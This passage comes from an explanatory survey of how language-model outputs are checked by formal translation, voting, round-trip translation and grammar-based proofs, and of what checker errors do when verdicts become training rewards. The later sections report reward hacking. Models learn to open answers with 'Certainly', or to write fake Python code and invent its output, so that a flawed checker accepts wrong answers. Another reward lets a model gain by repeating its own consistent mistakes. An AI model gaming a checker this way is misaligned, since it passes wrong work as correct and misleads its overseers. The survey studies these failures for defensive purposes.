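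Revision also gives a wrong answer more chances to pass. In a test with up to ten rounds, the source documents did not answer 14 of the questions. The service eventually approved an answer to one of these, while a panel of three language-model judges approved answers to nine.

Correcting the policy's rules can reduce both kinds of error. The researchers spent several hours correcting the rules of an airline's refund policy. One passage denied refunds to anyone who missed a flight that operated, while another granted them to passengers who had been denied boarding. On 62 test questions, wrong approvals fell from two to none and correct approvals rose from 11 to 20 of a possible 44. The test is small, and the researchers had kept only about a third of the questions separate from the corrections.

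### Why agreement is not correctness

Suppose each of three models mistranslates 10% of sentences. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 72.9% of sentences (0.9³) and all three are wrong on 0.1% (0.1³). Even if the wrong translations always matched, only one in 730 unanimous translations would be wrong.

Now suppose that every model makes the same error on 5% of sentences, perhaps because those sentences contain an ambiguous pronoun. On the other 95%, each model errs independently 5.3% of the time, so its total error rate is still 10%.

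| | Agree and are right | Agree and are wrong | Wrong agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, independent errors | 72.9% | at most 0.1% | at most 1 in 730 |
| Three models, shared errors | 80.8% | 5.0% | 1 in 17 |
| Ten models, shared errors | 55.3% | 5.0% | 1 in 12 |

With shared errors, adding models makes each agreement less reliable. Extra models remove correct agreements through their independent errors, while the shared errors remain.

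Amazon's results suggest that many of the service's errors are shared across translations. With one translation, it approved 4.8% of the wrong answers. If three translations had each failed independently at that rate, we would expect fewer than one wrong approval in the whole test, but there were ten. One likely cause is that all three translations use the same policy rules, so an error in those rules affects them all. Language models used as judges can share errors too. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models provided only about as much information as two independent judges.

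### Counting votes by proved equivalence

An overseer can also collect many translations and choose the most common one. Comparing them as text would split the vote among different wordings of the same formula. In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026) instead have a model write ten translations and use the SMT solver Z3 to group those that are provably equivalent. They measure how evenly the translations are spread across the groups with the entropy −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of group i. If we estimate pᵢ from group sizes, groups of 8, 1 and 1 have an entropy of 0.64, and groups of 4, 3 and 3 have 1.09.

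When entropy is low, the method takes a translation from the largest group. When it is moderate, a language model chooses between the two largest groups. When it is high, the method either merges the two leading translations or discards the example.

Voting alone helped little. In one test of a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, a translation picked at random was correct 24.1% of the time, compared with 25.9% for one from the largest group. One of the two largest groups was correct in 30.6% of cases, so the right answer was sometimes in the second-largest group. No way of counting votes could have helped with the 68.5% of examples for which all ten translations were wrong.

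The method was more useful for selecting training data. A small model trained on the selected translations solved 44.1% of a set of logic problems on the first attempt, compared with 39.9% for a model trained without this selection.

### Round trips through English

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes a way to check a single translation without a reference. A model turns a legal rule into a formula, translates the formula back into English, and turns that English into a second formula. Z3 then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they are not, a model decides which of the three steps first lost meaning, repairs it and redoes the later steps.

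The researchers used 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law and two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The formulas matched for 45–67% of the rules at first and 79–86% after up to three repairs, depending on the model and type of law. GPT-5.2 attributed most failures to the first step. When Claude located the errors instead, the match rate for GPT-5.2's translations rose to 91% for traffic law and 95% for wildlife law.

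A match is only moderate evidence that the first formula is right. A separate language model compared each original rule with the English version of its formula. It found them unrelated or contradictory 1.4 to 2.5 times as often when the formulas didn't match, but it also did so for about 16% of those that matched. One of the researchers judged 25 formulas without seeing the verdicts. Of the 14 that had passed, one had a detail wrong, compared with three of the 11 that had failed. The other eight failures were false alarms, which can happen because the error may be in the second or third step.

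The test can also miss errors because it never compares either formula with the original rule. Suppose a rule requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing lights, and the first formula omits the lights. The English version will omit them too, and so will the second formula, so the two formulas match. The method can detect a wrong formula only if translating it into English and back changes its meaning.

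In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) tested how well a round trip from formula to English and back detects errors, using small models with up to 7 billion parameters. They took correct formulas and changed one detail of the meaning in each, for example by removing a "not". On one set of logic problems, the round trip accepted 90.3% of the correct formulas but rejected only 22.0% of the altered ones. The results on Texas law were better, probably because a complicated rule tends to cause trouble at every step. An overseer should therefore also have someone compare the English version with the original.

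### Readings from a grammar

FOL-Proof, Clark and Katz's program, compares a model's formula with formulas that were not written by a language model. It uses the English Resource Grammar, a large set of hand-written rules for analysing English sentences. Fixed rules turn each analysis into a formula, and Z3 tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of the resulting formulas.

"Every student read a book" can mean that each student read a possibly different book or that there is one book they all read. The grammar produces both readings, and FOL-Proof accepts either.

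The program certifies a formula that matches a reading. It rejects a formula as "not derivable" only if it has examined every reading it can handle and none matches. If it runs out of time or otherwise can't complete the analysis, it abstains. It gives malformed formulas a separate verdict.

Clark and Katz wrote 2,000 test pairs of long sentences and formulas, half of them with one detail changed. FOL-Proof judged all 2,000 correctly. Their best language-model judge, with 7 billion parameters, accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but rejected only 49.9% of the altered ones. FOL-Proof also agreed with the reference on 99.7% of 3,000 model-written translations.

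The other ten errors on those translations were false acceptances caused by unusual readings. Half had the form "Some student read every book", which FOL-Proof accepted as "Every book was read by some student". The rest had the form "Some bird does not fly", which it accepted as "No bird flies". Clark and Katz treat both as ambiguous, but acknowledge that speakers don't normally intend the second. A formula needs to match only one reading, so for a contract or a law, a person still has to decide which reading applies.

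The researchers also used FOL-Proof to filter translations before a program solved the logic problems. A problem passed the filter only if every sentence in it had a certificate. All the program's answers were correct, but it answered only 25.5%, 56.7% and 70.2% of the problems in three collections. This rule is strict because problems contain many sentences. If each sentence has an independent 95% chance of passing, a problem with 20 sentences has only a 36% chance. When the researchers also used translations that lacked certificates, correct answers in the first collection rose from 25.5% to 79.0% of all problems, but 12% of the answers given were wrong.

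These collections use simple, regular English. The researchers also used a language model to help set conventions for each collection, and tested those conventions on some of its examples. On ordinary documents, FOL-Proof would probably abstain much more often.

### Choosing what people must read

The simplest policy is to approve outputs with a positive verdict and send everything else to people. When Amazon's service required three translations to agree, it approved 179 of the 1,689 answers in the main test, which would have left the other 89% to people or a revising model. After the corrections to the airline's policy, the service approved 20 of 62, or about a third.

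A good checker can also reduce how much people have to read. When Amazon's translations disagree, the service shows two of them and a case in which one is true and the other is false. The reader can then answer a specific question, such as whether a refund for a five-hour delay applies to passengers who travelled anyway.

People should also read a random sample of the approved outputs, because otherwise nobody would notice a false acceptance. If 300 randomly chosen approvals contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%, because a 1% rate would produce an error-free sample of that size only about 5% of the time.

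### When verdicts become rewards

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses how a checker's errors affect the training method described earlier, which compares a model's answers to the same problem with each other.

Suppose a checker accepts a share a of the wrong answers and rejects a share b of the correct ones. Correct answers then earn an average reward of 1 − b, and wrong answers earn a. The difference between them is

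J = 1 − a − b

For example, let a be 20% and b be 10%. Correct answers earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.2, so J is 0.7. If half of the answers are correct, the average reward is 0.55, which puts correct answers 0.35 above the average and wrong answers 0.35 below. With a perfect checker, these distances would be 0.5. The learning signal is therefore 70% as strong. (The training method also divides by the spread of the rewards, which hardly changes the result in this example.)

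If errors are random and J is positive, the theory predicts that the model learns more slowly but eventually reaches the same accuracy. With J at 0.5, it needs about twice as many steps. If J is zero, it learns nothing, and if J is negative, it gets worse.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on programming problems and randomly flipping some of the rewards. The model initially solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

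| Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would have caught up. False acceptances did more damage than false rejections at the same J, so J alone doesn't determine how much damage the errors do.

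The formula shows why a good filter can be a poor source of rewards. Of the two checkers tested earlier on MATH-500, the rule-based one has a J of 0.90 and the language model has a J of 0.50. Amazon's service has a J of 0.23 with one translation and 0.13 with three, because it fails to approve so many correct answers. The agreement rule makes approvals safer but would slow down training.

Much of this loss comes from giving "unknown" the same reward as "wrong". A developer could leave undecided answers out of the comparison instead, but the model might then learn to avoid penalties by writing answers that the checker can't decide. Sending at least a sample of undecided answers to a stronger checker reduces this incentive.

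### Errors that a model can learn to cause

Training can reinforce a checker's false acceptances if they are repeatable, but not if they are random, because random ones don't favour any particular kind of wrong answer. Suppose a checker accepts every answer that contains a certain word, and 1% of the model's wrong answers contain it. J starts at 0.99, so the checker looks excellent. But the only wrong answers that earn a reward are those with the word, so training makes the word more common. Once every answer contains it, the checker accepts all wrong answers and J is zero.

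*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports this in small models trained to add and subtract decimals. With a perfect checker, a model reached 85.6% accuracy, according to Gupta and Joshi. When the checker also accepted any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model learned to start with that word, and once every answer earned the same reward, it had nothing more to learn from. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model learned to write what looked like Python code and make up the code's output.

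The outcome depended on how common the rewarded behaviour was at the start and whether it usually accompanied correct answers. The initial error rate poorly predicted the outcome. In one experiment, the checker accepted answers slightly above or below the correct value, and accuracy stalled. When the researchers allowed errors on only one side, the checker accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but the model ended up worse, probably because it learned to aim too high or too low.

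Using a perfect checker at every tenth step was mostly enough to keep accuracy from stalling, but preventing a collapse required using one at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the rewarded pattern alongside correct reasoning.

A checker based on rewriting is a fixed program, so it makes the same mistake every time. If a rule wrongly turns √(x²) into x, every answer that relies on this error will pass. A model still has to discover the error, and some errors are too specific to be useful. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training with unit tests that were too weak. Close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, but the share of such programs did not grow during training. The errors were concentrated in particular tasks, so there may have been no general trick to learn.

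Agreement among a model's own answers is an especially risky reward, because the model can earn it by making the same mistake consistently. Gupta and Joshi describe a run that rewarded a model for matching its own majority answer. Within about 260 steps, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48%, while the average reward kept rising. Another study they cite used a Lean proof to check the majority answer. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for training with the answer key.

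### What must be trusted

An equivalence verdict depends on four parts, and each needs its own tests.

- The translator can omit a condition or choose the wrong reading. An overseer can change one detail of the source text, such as a limit or a "not", and check that the formula changes accordingly. Someone should also compare the original with an English version of the formula. An and colleagues generate this version from fixed templates, so a language model can't introduce new errors.
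- The rules can be false, incomplete or contradictory. Lean can check proofs of mathematical rules, and critical pairs reveal missing ones. A company's policy can't be proved correct, but a solver can generate specific cases from the translated rules, and an expert can judge whether each outcome is what the policy intends.
- The reference can be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a sample of database questions in which 62% had annotation errors. Experts should recheck a random sample, along with every item on which several good systems disagree with the reference.
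- The checker can contain bugs or accept a proof for the wrong reason. One safeguard is to separate the program that finds a proof from the one that accepts it, as *SemantEq* does. The overseer should also test the checker on wrong answers written to fool it. If the verdicts serve as rewards, Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.
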